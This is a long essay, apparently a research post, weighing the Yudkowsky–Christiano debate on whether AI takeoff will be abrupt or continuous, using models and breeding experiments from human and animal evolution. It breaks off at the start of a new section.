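In a population of 10,000, a mutation with an advantage of 1 per cent has a 2 per cent chance of spreading to everyone. If it does, it takes about 1,840 generations, or some 46,000 years at 25 years to a generation. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to 0.2 per cent and the time rises to about 460,000 years. The human line has had roughly 240,000 generations since it split from the chimpanzee line. That is enough time for only about 130 mutations with a 1 per cent advantage if they have to spread one after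 another, but for far more if they can spread at the same time.

Yudkowsky infers that the advantage from each improvement cannot have shrunk very much, because otherwise evolution would have stalled. He therefore rejects the combination of a small mental gap between apes and humans, a large amount of selection, and steeply falling fitness returns on each mutation. Progress might have seemed to accelerate because selection was rising, in which case returns could have been only linear, but he sees little room for them to have diminished.

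The formulas set a lower bound on how much each mutation increased fitness, but the conclusion is about how much it increased intelligence. Yudkowsky notices this problem in the case of sexual selection. If everyone wants to mate with whoever seems slightly cleverest, a tiny gain in cleverness brings a large gain in offspring, but an AI working on a scientific problem gets no such benefit. Cumulative culture could have had the same effect as sexual selection. As there came to be more worth learning, each small improvement in learning would have brought more offspring than the last. Mental improvements might then have been getting smaller while their fitness advantages held steady. This is the selection-shift explanation again, and the mathematics does not exclude it.

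The remaining conclusion is modest and differs slightly from the one Yudkowsky drew in 2021. The 2013 report puts a lower bound on returns. It states that rising selection should lead us to suspect a large mental gap produced by a lot of optimisation, "rather than small amounts of optimization yielding huge returns". But the emphasis in the later exchange is on how much a modest addition to an ape can do. The two claims are compatible, since many small, useful steps can add up to a modest number of genes. However, the more weight one puts on millions of years of intense selection, the less the human brain looks like an ape's brain with one part added.

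Nor did the report rest its prediction of rapid takeoff on the jump alone. It takes the curve from human evolution and asks what happens when the mind on the curve starts doing the optimising itself. Suppose, as the simplest case, that intelligence *I* rises in proportion to the total optimisation spent on it. Natural selection supplies optimisation at a steady rate, so intelligence rises by the same amount in each period:

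d*I*/d*t* = *c*

A self-improving mind supplies optimisation in proportion to its own intelligence, so the equation becomes

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*

If a mind improves itself at a rate proportional to its intelligence, its intelligence grows exponentially. If returns are better than linear, it grows even faster. Yudkowsky expects minds either to get stuck without outside help or to break through into very rapid growth, with only a narrow range between the two. But the equation describes a continuous takeoff. It gives a reason to expect speed, and Christiano also expects AI to speed up its own development. The equation yields a discontinuity only if we add the assumption that little happens until the mind takes over the work of improving it from its human designers.

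### Generality may come early and weak

Yudkowsky concedes that evolution selected neither humans nor chimpanzees for generality, and that humans "just wandered into" a region where it grew. He therefore expects the curve to look at least somewhat different when developers aim for generality on purpose. He saw signs of this in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT's release. MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games and Atari games without being told the rules, and GPT-3 both covered a wider range of tasks than an animal at a similar stage of mental evolution would. He considered their generality shallow and thought neither was as clever as a chimpanzee. He added that nobody had yet seen a system midway between the two kinds of generality.

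He makes his other concession in response to a passage in *Takeoff speeds* about universality, the ability to go on learning without limit, given enough time. Christiano argues that developers are trying to make useful systems, so if universality is extremely helpful, they will give up speed or accept higher costs to get it sooner, and the first universal systems will be poor at many other things. He thinks that people instead picture an early AI as a human with a handicap that shrinks each year, and expect the system to become universal and match humans in every other way on the day the handicap vanishes. In 2018, Christiano suspected that people could already build a universal AI but didn't bother because it would be very slow and no better at the tasks they cared about.

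Yudkowsky calls the main claim "very plausibly true". He expects general AI long before anyone tries to build something as complicated as a chimpanzee's brain, so he agrees that the first general AI may be weaker than a human. But he doesn't agree that this leaves much time. Once researchers have an exciting result, they can put a hundred times as much computing power into it, and he sees no reason why it should then take five years to become dangerous. A new general system might also have abilities that no early human had, such as writing code, doing exact arithmetic, inspecting its own program, or reaching a superhuman level at Go after a day of playing against itself.

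I think this is Yudkowsky's most damaging objection to Christiano's forecast, because it leads to an abrupt result even if the premise about developers is true. A weak start doesn't prevent a sudden jump if the next step is a hundred times larger. Whether such a step is available depends on how much money people are already spending.

Christiano told Yudkowsky that it is easier to improve things people have spent little on, and that big leaps tend to come when a large laboratory takes over from a lone programmer. He expected AI companies to be spending so much by the time general AI arrived that nobody could suddenly outspend the rest a hundredfold. He said he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if research spending ever went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

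### When a faster process overtakes a slower one

Christiano also responds to the worry that self-improving AI will appear suddenly. He argues that AI systems will contribute to AI research alongside people, very little at first, but that their contribution will grow faster than the human one and overtake it once the two are equal. He compares predicting that AI will go straight from contributing nothing to doubling its ability every ten seconds with predicting that cultural evolution will be infinitely fast. The obvious prediction, he says, is that cultural evolution overtakes genetic evolution once it is as fast.

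Suppose that genes improve some skill by one unit in a given period and culture improves it by a tenth of a unit. Hardly anyone would notice culture's share. At the crossing point, where culture also adds a full unit, the total rate has doubled, and after that culture contributes most of the improvement. The skill improves faster and faster without ever jumping. For AI, Christiano suggests starting at the crossing point and asking how long the systems take to become twice as useful. He guesses about a year, then six months, then three. If the intervals keep halving, they never add up to more than two years, so his continuous takeoff is still alarmingly fast.

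Yudkowsky replied by asking when in hominid history intelligence had been exactly as fast as evolution. Nobody knows, but Christiano doesn't need a date, because if both rates changed continuously, they must have been equal at some point. That is true of almost any two processes in which one overtakes the other, however, and it leaves open how quickly the gap then grows. In the human case, it grew extremely quickly by evolutionary standards. Yudkowsky notes that people went from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being just able to build AI in about 10,000 years.

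Christiano makes one exception, which is that he thinks a hard takeoff is very likely if people refuse to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it can do, and then one day change their minds. His case for a gradual crossing therefore depends on people using each improvement as it comes.

### A possible design and the path to it

The existence of humans proves that a general mind is possible, and that small genetic steps can lead to one from an ape. It doesn't prove that every path to one yields little until the last step. Yudkowsky goes further, saying that evolution produced no creature with 95 per cent of human generality and 10 per cent of human impact, and that the reason was the nature of the cognitive technology rather than what evolution was optimising for. But hominid history contains only one search, which wasn't selecting for generality. To tell the two reasons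 apart, we would need to see what a search that did select for generality produced along the way.

Evolution also produced intermediate creatures. Yudkowsky grants, half joking, that it made *Homo erectus*, a somewhat inferior human, on the way to making us. Astral Codex Ten notes that *Homo erectus* probably had language but no mathematics, and that it spread over most of the Old World without dominating it as modern humans do. It looks like a useful precursor if we measure territory, but hardly one if we measure technology. Predicting whether AI will arrive with warning requires deciding which of these measures is more like economic usefulness.

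Engineers may not follow evolution's path. Yudkowsky points out that freely rotating wheels are highly efficient, yet evolution has produced them only a few times. Designs that are hard to reach through small genetic changes can be easy for people to build, and presumably the reverse is also true. In 2021 he accepted that a different cognitive technology might offer a smoother path, and that gradient descent was a small step toward one.

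Yudkowsky was much less willing to accept that developers would know where to look. He reads Christiano as assuming a world without secrets, in which many companies can see every profitable route to general AI and have already invested in it. Yudkowsky thinks important inventions often come from a corner of a field where few people were working. If so, a lot of money could go into AI without much of it reaching the approach that matters, and developers who aim at usefulness might not find the useful precursors first.

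*My Thoughts on Takeoff Speeds* raises a different doubt, about whether optimising directly for a known target makes progress smooth. It treats all possible designs as a landscape in which height represents performance. Evolution and gradient descent both move in small steps, so if performance changes suddenly, the ground there must be steep. The jump in human evolution is therefore some evidence that the landscape of intelligence has cliffs. Because these methods look for the direction of greatest change, a search that optimises intelligence directly should be more likely to reach a cliff than one that optimises something else. Developers who understood the landscape well enough to take large steps could see even more abrupt change.

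The post acknowledges that one can invent landscapes in which the opposite happens, and concludes that evolution is only weak evidence for abrupt progress. That seems about right, but the argument leaves out timing. A search aimed directly at intelligence will tend to climb a cliff as soon as it comes within reach, when there may be few other abilities for the new one to build on. Apes, by contrast, had accumulated good eyesight, memory and social skill before selection began to favour technological ability. So a direct search may meet more cliffs and still gain less from each one.

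A commenter defended Christiano on other grounds. If evolution only began to optimise for general intelligence very late, everything before that is irrelevant, and the change after that point could have been continuous but fast. The commenter concluded that evolution tells us little about AI either way. Another objection in the post is that AI researchers have mostly optimised narrow proxies for intelligence, such as skill at a particular game, and may never have a true measure of it. This is harder to dismiss, because although Christiano's argument requires researchers to optimise usefulness rather than intelligence itself, a test score can be a poor proxy for usefulness too.

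### Von Neumann and the average person

In 2018, a reader put to Christiano the comparison between von Neumann and an average person. This looks at first like better evidence for Yudkowsky's side, because it doesn't involve a change in what evolution was selecting for. Christiano replied only that his explanation still applies in a weaker form.

A better answer is that many people fall between an average person and von Neumann in ability. Good students, competent engineers and distinguished mathematicians all do useful work, and each is only a little less able than someone else. Astral Codex Ten makes a related comparison with the mathematician Terence Tao, whose advantage is hard to specify over someone slightly less gifted but complete over an average person. In these examples, the returns to ability look steep but continuous. An AI developer making progress along such a curve would have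 valuable systems at every stage, but they would give little useful warning if each stage took only a few weeks.

Astral Codex Ten concluded from the exchange that the chimpanzee comparison shouldn't carry too much weight. It also found Yudkowsky's position a little inconsistent, since he wants people to reason about how AI will work instead of trading analogies, yet keeps returning to chimpanzees. On the wider dispute, however, other readers moved towards Yudkowsky. The median answer in a simple survey rose from 5 to 7, on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky). Users of the forecasting site Metaculus still gave Christiano's version of a slow takeoff a 69 per cent chance, about 4 per cent lower than before the debate.

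## Models of a shift in selection and of a threshold

Yudkowsky complained that Christiano had given no curve relating effort to ability, and ability to effects on the world. Nobody has measured such a curve for our ancestors, but simple models show what shape it would have under each explanation of the jump. A shift in selection and a threshold can both produce an abrupt rise, but they would have led to different outcomes if selection had favoured the valuable ability from the start, as Christiano thinks it does in AI development.

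### A shift in what selection favours

Biologists predict how several traits will evolve together with an equation named after the theoretical biologist Russell Lande:

Δ*z* = *G*β

Here Δ*z* is the change in each trait's average over one generation, and β is the selection pressure on each trait, measured as the slope of the line relating the trait to relative fitness. *G* is a table of genetic variances and covariances. A trait's variance is how much individuals differ in it for genetic reasons, and selection can't change a trait without such differences. The covariance of two traits is how far the genes that raise one also tend to raise the other. *Floral signals evolve in a predictable way under artificial and pollinator selection* divides the predicted change in a trait into a direct part, due to selection on the trait itself, and an indirect part, called a correlated response, due to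 selection on traits that share genes with it.

Suppose an ape has two traits, skill at foraging and skill at culture (learning from others and teaching them). Each has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.1. These numbers are invented. The equation then becomes

change in foraging = 1 × β(foraging) + 0.1 × β(culture)

change in culture = 0.1 × β(foraging) + 1 × β(culture)

For 100 periods, selection with a strength of 1 acts on foraging alone. (A period can be any number of generations. If it is 100 generations, an animal one unit better than average at foraging needs to leave only 1 per cent more offspring.) Foraging rises by 1 a period and culture by 0.1, so culture reaches 10. Then selection of the same strength acts on culture instead. Culture now rises by 1 a period and reaches 20 after ten more periods, so half of the cultural skill appears in the last eleventh of the time.

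Now compare a species in which selection favours culture throughout.

| Periods | Shifted selection: foraging | Shifted selection: culture | Direct selection: foraging | Direct selection: culture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 | 20 |
| 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| 110 | 101 | 20 | 11 | 110 |

Under direct selection, culture grows at a constant pace and reaches 20 after 20 periods instead of 110. In this example, Christiano is right that direct selection makes progress smoother, and Shulman and Bostrom are right that it requires less search. However, both results hold together only because Lande's equation is linear. As long as *G* stays the same, equal selection always produces equal change, so the equation cannot produce a threshold with any numbers.

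The example also illustrates Christiano's premise that a measure under optimisation moves steadily while others can leap. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* defines the selection pressure on a trait as the rate at which the logarithm of average fitness changes with the trait's average. The favoured trait rises by one unit a period before and after the shift, and each unit raises that logarithm by the same amount. Selection therefore adds to fitness at the same rate throughout, while culture speeds up tenfold.

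When selection shifts, the pace of culture increases by a factor of its variance divided by its covariance with foraging. If the covariance were 0.5, culture would already stand at 50 when selection shifted, and its pace would only double. If the covariance were zero, culture wouldn't rise at all until the shift. Christiano's argument requires a covariance between these values, small enough to make the change abrupt but large enough for apes to have developed some culture. Nobody knows the covariance for early hominids, although breeders have measured correlated responses to selection in living animals.

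The example is not a reconstruction. Watanabe (2023), in *Exact expressions and numerical evaluation of average evolvability measures*, notes that Lande's equation holds only under simplifying conditions. Houchmandzadeh (2013), in *An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations*, notes that the single-trait version relies strongly on parental genotypes having a bell-shaped distribution, a distribution nobody can observe. In the example, foraging moves by 100 genetic standard deviations over 100 periods, and no real population would keep the same variances and covariances over such a large change. The example also assumes that selection shifts from foraging to culture, and Lande's equation gives no reason why it should.

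### Fidelity and its steep payoff

A threshold can arise from the way skills pass between animals. Let *p* be transmission fidelity, the probability that a learner copies a skill correctly, and suppose that everyone who has the skill shows it to one learner. Counting the inventor, the expected number of animals that ever have the skill is

1 + *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + … = 1/(1 − *p*)

Ngo points out that moving from 90 to 95 per cent fidelity doubles the length of this chain, from 10 to 20. Moving from 98 to 99 per cent also doubles it, from 50 to 100, because halving the error rate doubles the length. Suppose that selection favours fidelity from the start and raises it by one percentage point a period, beginning at 50 per cent.

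| Periods | Fidelity | Expected length of chain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2 |
| 25 | 75% | 4 |
| 40 | 90% | 10 |
| 45 | 95% | 20 |
| 48 | 98% | 50 |
| 49 | 99% | 100 |

The chain takes 40 periods to grow from 2 to 10 and another nine to grow from 10 to 100. Selection has not changed and fidelity has risen at a constant rate, so the abrupt growth comes entirely from how the chain's length depends on fidelity.

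To combine the two examples, suppose that selection on some other trait first raises fidelity by only a tenth of a point per period. After 100 periods, fidelity is 60 per cent and the chain is 2.5. Selection then shifts to fidelity, which reaches 99 per cent after 39 more periods, or 139 in total. Direct selection from the start takes only 49 periods, which removes a very long wait, but the last nine periods are the same in both cases. If the usefulness of an AI system depends on some underlying property in the way the chain depends on fidelity, developers who improve that property steadily will still see usefulness rise sharply.

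This result depends on fidelity rising in equal steps, but the last few errors may well be the hardest to remove. If each period removes a tenth of the remaining errors, the chain grows rapidly but evenly, by about 11 per cent a period. Both versions meet the definition of a continuous takeoff, because the chain passes through every length on the way to 100.

Higher fidelity also benefits the individual animal far less than the group. A youngster with 95 per cent fidelity instead of 90 is only slightly more likely to pick up a skill that its mother has, and the doubling of the chain mostly benefits later animals. Selection among individuals might therefore do little to raise fidelity even where a small improvement would greatly increase what the group knows, as Christiano's premise about individuals and groups implies.

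A reader of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* objected that some skills are easier to copy than others. Catching a fish, for example, is easier to copy than building a house. Each skill may go abruptly from hard to easy to copy, but if different skills do so at different times, the total number of skills a group can pass on, which is what matters, may grow smoothly. Ngo thought this was a good point, but replied that copying fidelity is probably more important when some skills are prerequisites for others, as in cumulative culture.

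A small calculation supports both. Suppose a complex skill has ten steps and a learner must copy all of them correctly. At 90 per cent fidelity per step, the learner gets the whole skill right only 35 per cent of the time, and the skill passes along a chain of about 1.5 animals on average before it is lost. The average chain is 2.5 animals at 95 per cent fidelity and about 10 at 99 per cent. A one-step skill reaches 10 at only 90 per cent. As fidelity rises, simple skills therefore become durable well before complex ones, which spreads out the rise, as the reader expected. But a group that needs the complex skills to go further gains very little until fidelity is extremely high.

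### When a culture begins to accumulate

Cumulative culture requires both long chains of transmission and people who improve what they pass on. Lewis and Laland (2012), in *Transmission fidelity is the key to the build-up of cumulative culture*, simulated both. A group starts with two simple traits out of a possible ten. At each step, the group either invents another of the simple traits, combines two traits it has, modifies one, or loses one. Useful traits are less likely to be lost than useless ones. Lewis and Laland tested 56 combinations of probabilities for these four events, running each combination ten times for 5,000 steps.

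Lewis and Laland's simulation represents fidelity indirectly, through the rate at which traits are lost. Earlier modelling had found that a trait's lifetime rises exponentially with fidelity, and they confirmed this. They measured cultural richness with a single score combining the number, complexity and usefulness of traits. Considered separately, the rate of loss accounted for 75 per cent of the variation in this score, the rate of combination for 30 per cent and the rate of modification for about 10 per cent. The rate of new invention had no significant effect. Culture accumulated only where losses made up at most half of all events, and it became very much richer as that share fell from 50 to 40 per cent.

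Lewis and Laland describe this as a critical threshold, which falls at one half because of how they set up the simulation. If a share *r* of events removes a trait and each of the others adds at most one, the number of traits changes on average by at most 1 − 2*r* per event. At a loss rate of 0.6, the group keeps losing all its traits. At 0.5 gains and losses balance, and at 0.4 the group can gain up to a thousand traits in 5,000 events. One half therefore has no special significance for real apes. More generally, though, any group that loses skills faster than it gains them will stay near zero, and a slight improvement can be enough for skills to accumulate. Lewis and Laland also let the four rates vary independently, and loss still mattered most.

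High fidelity keeps losses low, but that didn't guarantee rapid growth either. With the loss rate fixed at 0.4, the number of traits grew exponentially when combination and modification were common, but levelled off when new invention made up half of all creative events. This is probably because the ten simple traits soon run out, and then only combination and modification can replace what the group loses.

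These results favour the threshold explanation, since a modest change in copying fidelity has a very large effect. But the simulation includes no genes and no disadvantage to accurate copying, so it cannot show whether natural selection would improve fidelity in a species that lacked it. Lewis and Laland also pointed out that nobody had measured typical fidelity in different species, so it was unknown where chimpanzees stood relative to any threshold.

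Laboratory experiments support the general link between fidelity and accumulation in people. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study* reviews experiments in which chains of volunteers make and pass on objects such as paper aeroplanes, baskets and hand-axes. Improvements were more likely to build up when the volunteers could teach or talk. Some chains improved their products even though nobody in them understood why the improvements worked.

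### Copying when few others copy

Whether selection would favour better copying depends on what there is to copy. *Why Culture is Common, but Cultural Evolution is Rare* (Boyd and Richerson, 1996) distinguishes learning by observation from a simpler process called local enhancement. For example, early hominids might sometimes discover by themselves how to knock useful flakes off a stone. Youngsters who stay near the flake-makers spend more time around suitable stones, so more of them make the same discovery. The habit can last for generations this way, but if a talented individual finds a better technique, it is lost when that individual dies, because every youngster starts from scratch. Only a youngster that learns by watching can start from the better technique.

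Boyd and Richerson then ask when selection would favour a costly ability to learn by watching. In the simpler of their two models, a skill raises fitness by *D*. An animal has a probability δ of acquiring it alone, and in each generation there is a probability γ that the environment changes and makes the old skill useless. Copiers look at one member of the previous generation and learn the skill if that animal has it. Otherwise, they try to work it out for themselves. The ability to copy reduces fitness by *K*. If learning costs the same either way, a few copiers among non-copiers will increase only if

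δ(1 − γ)(1 − δ)*D* > *K*

But if everyone is already a copier, the ability persists as long as

δ(1 − γ)(1 − δ)*D* / [γ + (1 − γ)δ] > *K*

Suppose that only 5 per cent of animals would ever discover the skill alone, that the environment changes once in a hundred generations on average, and that the skill adds 1 to fitness. Copying can then spread when rare only if it lowers fitness by less than about 0.05, but it can persist when common even if it lowers fitness by up to about 0.79. Rare copiers do badly because 95 per cent of the animals they might watch lack the skill. Once everyone copies, the skill spreads between environmental changes, and on average about 84 per cent of the population has it.

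With these numbers, an ability to copy that lowers fitness by 0.1 cannot spread when it is rare, but it persists once it is established. The formulas in Boyd and Richerson's appendix imply that copiers would have to make up about 56 per cent of the population before selection favoured copying. They call this barrier an "adaptive valley". Their other model, in which behaviour can improve beyond what any individual could invent, also has one. A lone copier gains at most what one animal can learn in a lifetime, whereas a member of a copying population can gain much of what many generations have learned.

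This model has both a barrier to selection and a steep payoff. When copiers make up less than 56 per cent of the population, selection works against copying even though a population of copiers would do far better, which is close to what Christiano has in mind. Above 56 per cent, selection favours copying, the ability spreads towards universal adoption, and the species starts to accumulate knowledge. Once something has raised copiers to that share, the shift needs no other outside cause.

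A breeder who kept the best copiers in every generation would cross the valley easily, because even the early stages of copying would be rewarded. A breeder with the same final goal who kept the animals that found the most food would have difficulty, because a copier among non-copiers finds hardly any more food than its neighbours. Christiano's argument about AI seems to require either that developers select as the first breeder does or that usefulness has no such valley.

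Boyd and Richerson suggest that the ability to learn by watching first spread as a side effect of selection for predicting companions' behaviour. Animals that could recognise that others have beliefs and goals would have predicted better, and the same capacity might have let them copy what they saw. In the terms of Lande's equation, copying would have begun as a correlated response. Boyd and Richerson doubt that intelligence and social life are enough to produce copying. Capuchin monkeys (*Cebus*) are very clever and live in groups, yet they made no use of observational learning in good laboratory studies. But researchers tend to accept imitation only after excluding every other explanation, so some animals may copy more than studies have shown.

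*The evolution of high-fidelity social learning* (2020) gives further reasons to expect the ability to be rare. In its model, accurate copying evolves when individual learning is infrequent and carries a large fitness penalty, and is more robust when traits are simple and adaptive problems are easy. These conditions don't suit cumulative culture well, because its greatest benefits come from complicated skills.

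### Knowledge that pays for larger brains

The models above leave out brain size. *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis* (Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues, 2018) includes it and lets knowledge and selection change each other. The model simulates 50 groups that begin with ten individuals each. A larger brain can hold more useful knowledge but raises the risk of death, with the maximum risk growing as the square of brain size. Knowledge reduces that risk and lets a group support more members. Individuals inherit their brain size and their tendency to learn from others instead of alone. Each run lasts 200,000 generations, which at 25 to 30 years a generation is roughly the time since humans and chimpanzees separated.

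In most runs, the simulated species kept learning mainly by individual effort. Under a narrow range of conditions, a feedback loop began in which knowledge supported larger brains, larger brains held more knowledge, and bigger groups offered more to learn, which favoured even more learning from others. Muthukrishna and colleagues counted knowledge as cumulative if an individual with an average brain would have had less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of acquiring that much alone.

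Fidelity again made the largest difference. When every individual began as a social learner, cumulative culture appeared under many conditions once fidelity exceeded about 85 per cent. When none did, which Muthukrishna and colleagues think is closer to reality, the required fidelity rose to nearly 100 per cent. They acknowledge that their model was somewhat biased against social learning, because individuals who tried it could miss a second chance to learn alone. The difference between the two starting points nevertheless agrees with Boyd and Richerson's valley, which is shallower when more of the population already copies.

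Even the runs that began with social learners didn't go straight to cumulative culture. At the beginning nobody knew anything, so copying was useless and individual learners quickly took over. Where they built up enough knowledge, copying became useful and social learners could return. Selection changed direction because of what the population itself knew, so this sort of shift doesn't need a new climate or a new predator.

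Another result fits Christiano's argument less well. Muthukrishna and colleagues varied how strongly knowledge increased an individual's share of births. Cumulative culture was most common when this advantage was slight, and less common when it was absent or strong. Under a strong advantage, populations rapidly evolved larger brains for individual learning and lost the variation in social learning they would later have needed, and many died out. Knowledge is the useful product in this simulation, so rewarding it more heavily sometimes kept cumulative culture from evolving. The earlier example with Lande's equation could not have shown this because it kept the variances fixed. However, cumulative culture did need an environment in which knowledge greatly improved survival, so the problem seems to be competition between individuals rather than rewarding knowledge as such.

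The simulation supports parts of both explanations. Its feedback loop changes what selection favours, and its outcomes differ sharply above and below a certain fidelity. But fidelity is fixed within each run, so runs at 80 and 95 per cent represent two different species rather than one species improving. The threshold therefore describes which species take off, but not how suddenly any of them would do so. Muthukrishna and colleagues suspect that fidelity would have risen if they had let it evolve, and say that a future model should allow this.

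Muthukrishna and colleagues also compared their simulated species with real ones. Among the simulated species that relied mainly on social learning, the correlation between brain size and group size was 0.72, compared with 0.48 to 0.61 measured in primates. This gives some support to the general idea that brains grew to hold knowledge. It is little evidence about the human take-off, which they treat as a separate hypothesis that could be wrong even if the general one is correct.

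Fidelity has changed over human history. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* cites the argument that a growing body of knowledge favours more faithful transmission. Adults in many hunter-gatherer societies teach by letting children watch, perhaps slowing down their movements. Many pastoralist societies instruct children more explicitly, and compulsory schooling emerged in response to the Industrial Revolution. Some of these improvements were cultural and could spread without genetic change. If the benefits of fidelity rise steeply, such improvements could help to explain why technology grew rapidly after brains had stopped growing. A shift in natural selection on genes would have been much too slow to explain that growth alone.

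### Why other animals lack advanced culture

Ngo separates cultural skills, such as language, imitation and teaching, from general cognitive skills like memory and from social skills like reading emotions. He thinks that chimpanzees are good at the general and social skills but seriously lack the cultural ones. He gives three possible explanations, with his rough credence that each is the most important:

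- Advanced cultural skills are not very useful to a species whose general and social skills are below the human level (40 per cent).
- Selection does not directly favour them in such a species (45 per cent).
- They are too complex for such a species to acquire (15 per cent).

Each of these possibilities has a counterpart in Lande's equation. If selection does not favour cultural skills, the selection pressure on them is close to zero, but there is plenty of variation, so a breeder could make rapid progress. If the skills are too complex, the variation is missing until other abilities are in place, and a breeder could make little progress before then. If the skills are not very useful, a breeder could produce apes with excellent cultural skills, but the apes would gain little from them.

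Only the explanation based on selection clearly supports Christiano. Ngo thinks the other two would make sudden progress in AI more likely, because both imply that an important skill becomes much easier to acquire or much more valuable once other skills are good enough. He gives those two a combined credence of 55 per cent, so his estimates lean slightly against Christiano. They are one person's judgement, and he calls them very rough.

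To argue that culture may have been of little use at first, Ngo relies mainly on Lewis and Laland's work on copying fidelity. As general and social skills improve, animals make fewer copying errors, and culture could suddenly become worth having. He adds that culture may become much more useful in larger groups, which, according to the anthropologist Robin Dunbar, drove the growth of human brains. Both points show that the benefit of culture could rise steeply later, but not that a little culture would be useless to a chimpanzee.

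The case for weak selection rests on the fact that culture takes more than one participant. The first speaker of a language has nobody to talk to. Listeners may be deceived, and speakers who share useful information can't be sure anyone will return the favour. These problems resemble Boyd and Richerson's valley, with distrust as an additional obstacle. Ngo notes, however, that many forms of altruism have overcome similar problems by starting among relatives, and that Laland thinks language may have begun the same way. Chimpanzees sometimes help one another, so if early culture would have been even more useful to them, it is hard to see why it didn't emerge too.

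Ngo finds the complexity of cultural skills the hardest to judge. Human infants learn language very easily, which may have required a lot of earlier selection for general cognitive skills. Recursive grammar, which lets speakers put one phrase inside another, might have needed complex adaptations of its own, or it might merely reflect how our ancestors already thought.

Ngo also gave even odds that simple changes would make chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture. Shah replied that such changes must exist, since humans could hardly have evolved otherwise, and that the question is whether AI developers would overlook their equivalents. Ngo then explained that by "simple" he meant changes that moderate selection specifically for early culture could produce in a relatively short period, perhaps 100,000 years, or about 4,000 generations of 25 years each. He found it plausible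 that strong artificial selection could give chimpanzees useful cultural skills in only a few thousand years, or little more than a hundred generations. This was why he gave weak selection the highest credence of the three despite his doubts about it.

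## Breeding experiments on learning and brain size

Nobody has tried Ngo's thought experiment of breeding monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. Shah expects the monkeys to advance more steadily than our ancestors did, because the breeders could reward early signs of culture. Ngo leans slightly the other way, because he suspects that a little culture may not help an animal much until its other abilities are close to human. He chose monkeys because chimpanzees may already have so many of those other abilities that a sharp jump is unavoidable.

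Researchers have bred other organisms for learning, brain size, tameness and, in maize, the oil content of the kernel. These experiments test Christiano's assumptions that a trait under direct selection changes steadily and that other traits can change abruptly, but they can't settle the disagreement.

### A century of selection on maize

Maize doesn't learn, but it offers an unusually long record of selection on a single measure. The University of Illinois began breeding separate strains for high oil, low oil, high protein and low protein in 1896. *From Means to QTL* (Dudley, 2007) reports that the high-oil strain had gone through 106 generations by 2005, roughly one a year. The table combines early figures from *Ten Generations of Corn Breeding* (Smith, 1908) with the 1947 harvest and the rounded values for generation 100 in *Recurrent Selection for Transgene Activity Levels in Maize Results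 in Proxy Selection*.

| Generation | Oil in the high-oil strain | Protein in the high-protein strain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.70% | 10.92% |
| 10 | 7.37% | 14.26% |
| about 48 (1947) | 13.45% | 19.24% |
| 100 | 20% | 32% |

Both strains ended far outside the range of the original maize, with no great leap between these dates. The pace varied, with protein rising by about 0.33 percentage points a generation at first, then by about 0.13, and then by about 0.25 over the second half of the century. Oil content also varied between harvests, rising from 14.25 per cent in 1948 to 15.36 per cent in 1949, an exceptionally good season for oil. That increase equalled about six years of progress at the average rate until then.

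*Predicted and actual responses during long-term selection for chemical composition in maize* reviews 61 generations of selection and describes the response as irregular. Extending the trend lines gave seriously inaccurate predictions in at least 9 of 12 cases. A trait can therefore improve continuously for a century and still be hard to forecast, so continuous progress in AI would not necessarily be predictable.

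The genetics helps explain why there were no leaps. Researchers crossed the high-oil and low-oil strains at generation 70 and traced the difference to at least 50 places in the genome, none of which accounted for more than 2 per cent of it, according to *Quantitative Genetics in the Genomics Era*. When so many genes each contribute a little, selection has to change the trait in small steps. This isn't evidence about traits that depend on a few genes with large effects, or on several abilities that are useless until all are present.

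Dudley found no progress in either low strain after generation 76. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* explains that the low-oil strain had almost no oil left to lose, and that the low-protein strain had presumably reached the minimum a living seed needs. The high strains kept responding to selection, even though the breeders never brought in new plants. Some of the variation may have been new. The University of Illinois describes a useful mutation that seems to have arisen during the experiment, because researchers have not found it in other maize. They can't be certain, since their predecessors threw out the original seed in the 1920s.

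### Flies that learn which fruit was bitter

*Experimental evolution of learning ability in fruit flies* (Mery and Kawecki, 2002) reports the closest experiment to a shift in selection on learning. In every generation, 150 flies from each population were given two jellies to lay eggs on, one made with orange juice and the other with pineapple. For the first three hours, one jelly also contained quinine, which tastes bitter to flies. Mery and Kawecki then replaced both jellies with fresh ones without quinine, and did so again three hours later. They bred the next generation from 250 of the eggs laid in the last three hours on the fruit that had not contained quinine. They switched the bitter fruit every generation, so an inborn preference for one fruit didn't help. Eight populations went through this procedure, and eight control populations were never exposed to quinine.

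At first, the flies' experience in the first three hours did not affect where they later laid their eggs. From about generation 15, the selected flies clearly avoided the fruit that had been bitter. Most of the change came within the first 20 generations, and Mery and Kawecki think progress then slowed because the populations had lost genetic variation. The flies also lost part of their gain when an insecticide accident interrupted selection for five generations.

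In his doctoral thesis, *Experimental Evolutionary Biology of Learning in Drosophila melanogaster*, Mery (2003) contrasts this method with ordinary artificial selection, in which a breeder keeps the animals with the best learning scores regardless of any disadvantages they have. In the fly experiment, nobody scored individual flies. A fly could also have left more offspring by laying more eggs on both fruits, but the number of eggs didn't change. Learning improved because the researchers had created an environment in which better learners left more offspring.

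This supports an important part of the selection-shift explanation. Wild flies already had the genetic variation for much better learning, and about twenty generations of suitable selection were enough to bring it out. Kawecki, in *Evolutionary Ecology of Learning*, thinks natural selection had not already produced better learners because the costs probably outweigh the benefits. Selected females' lives were 15 per cent shorter than those of controls, and selected males' were 10 per cent shorter. When larvae competed with a standard strain for scarce food, selected flies made up about 55 per cent of the survivors, compared with about 80 per cent for control flies. Burger, Kolß and colleagues (2008), in *Learning ability and longevity*, found that the trade-off also worked in reverse, with flies from long-lived lines learning almost 40 per cent worse early in life.

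The fly experiment also shows that an improvement in an existing ability can look like the sudden appearance of a new one. The ancestors showed no detectable learning in the test used for selection because the test was too hard to reveal what they could do. The control flies could also learn, but they needed between 135 and 225 minutes of training in total to change their behaviour, whereas the selected flies needed a single 45-minute session. After 315 minutes, both groups did equally well.

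### What a learning test selects

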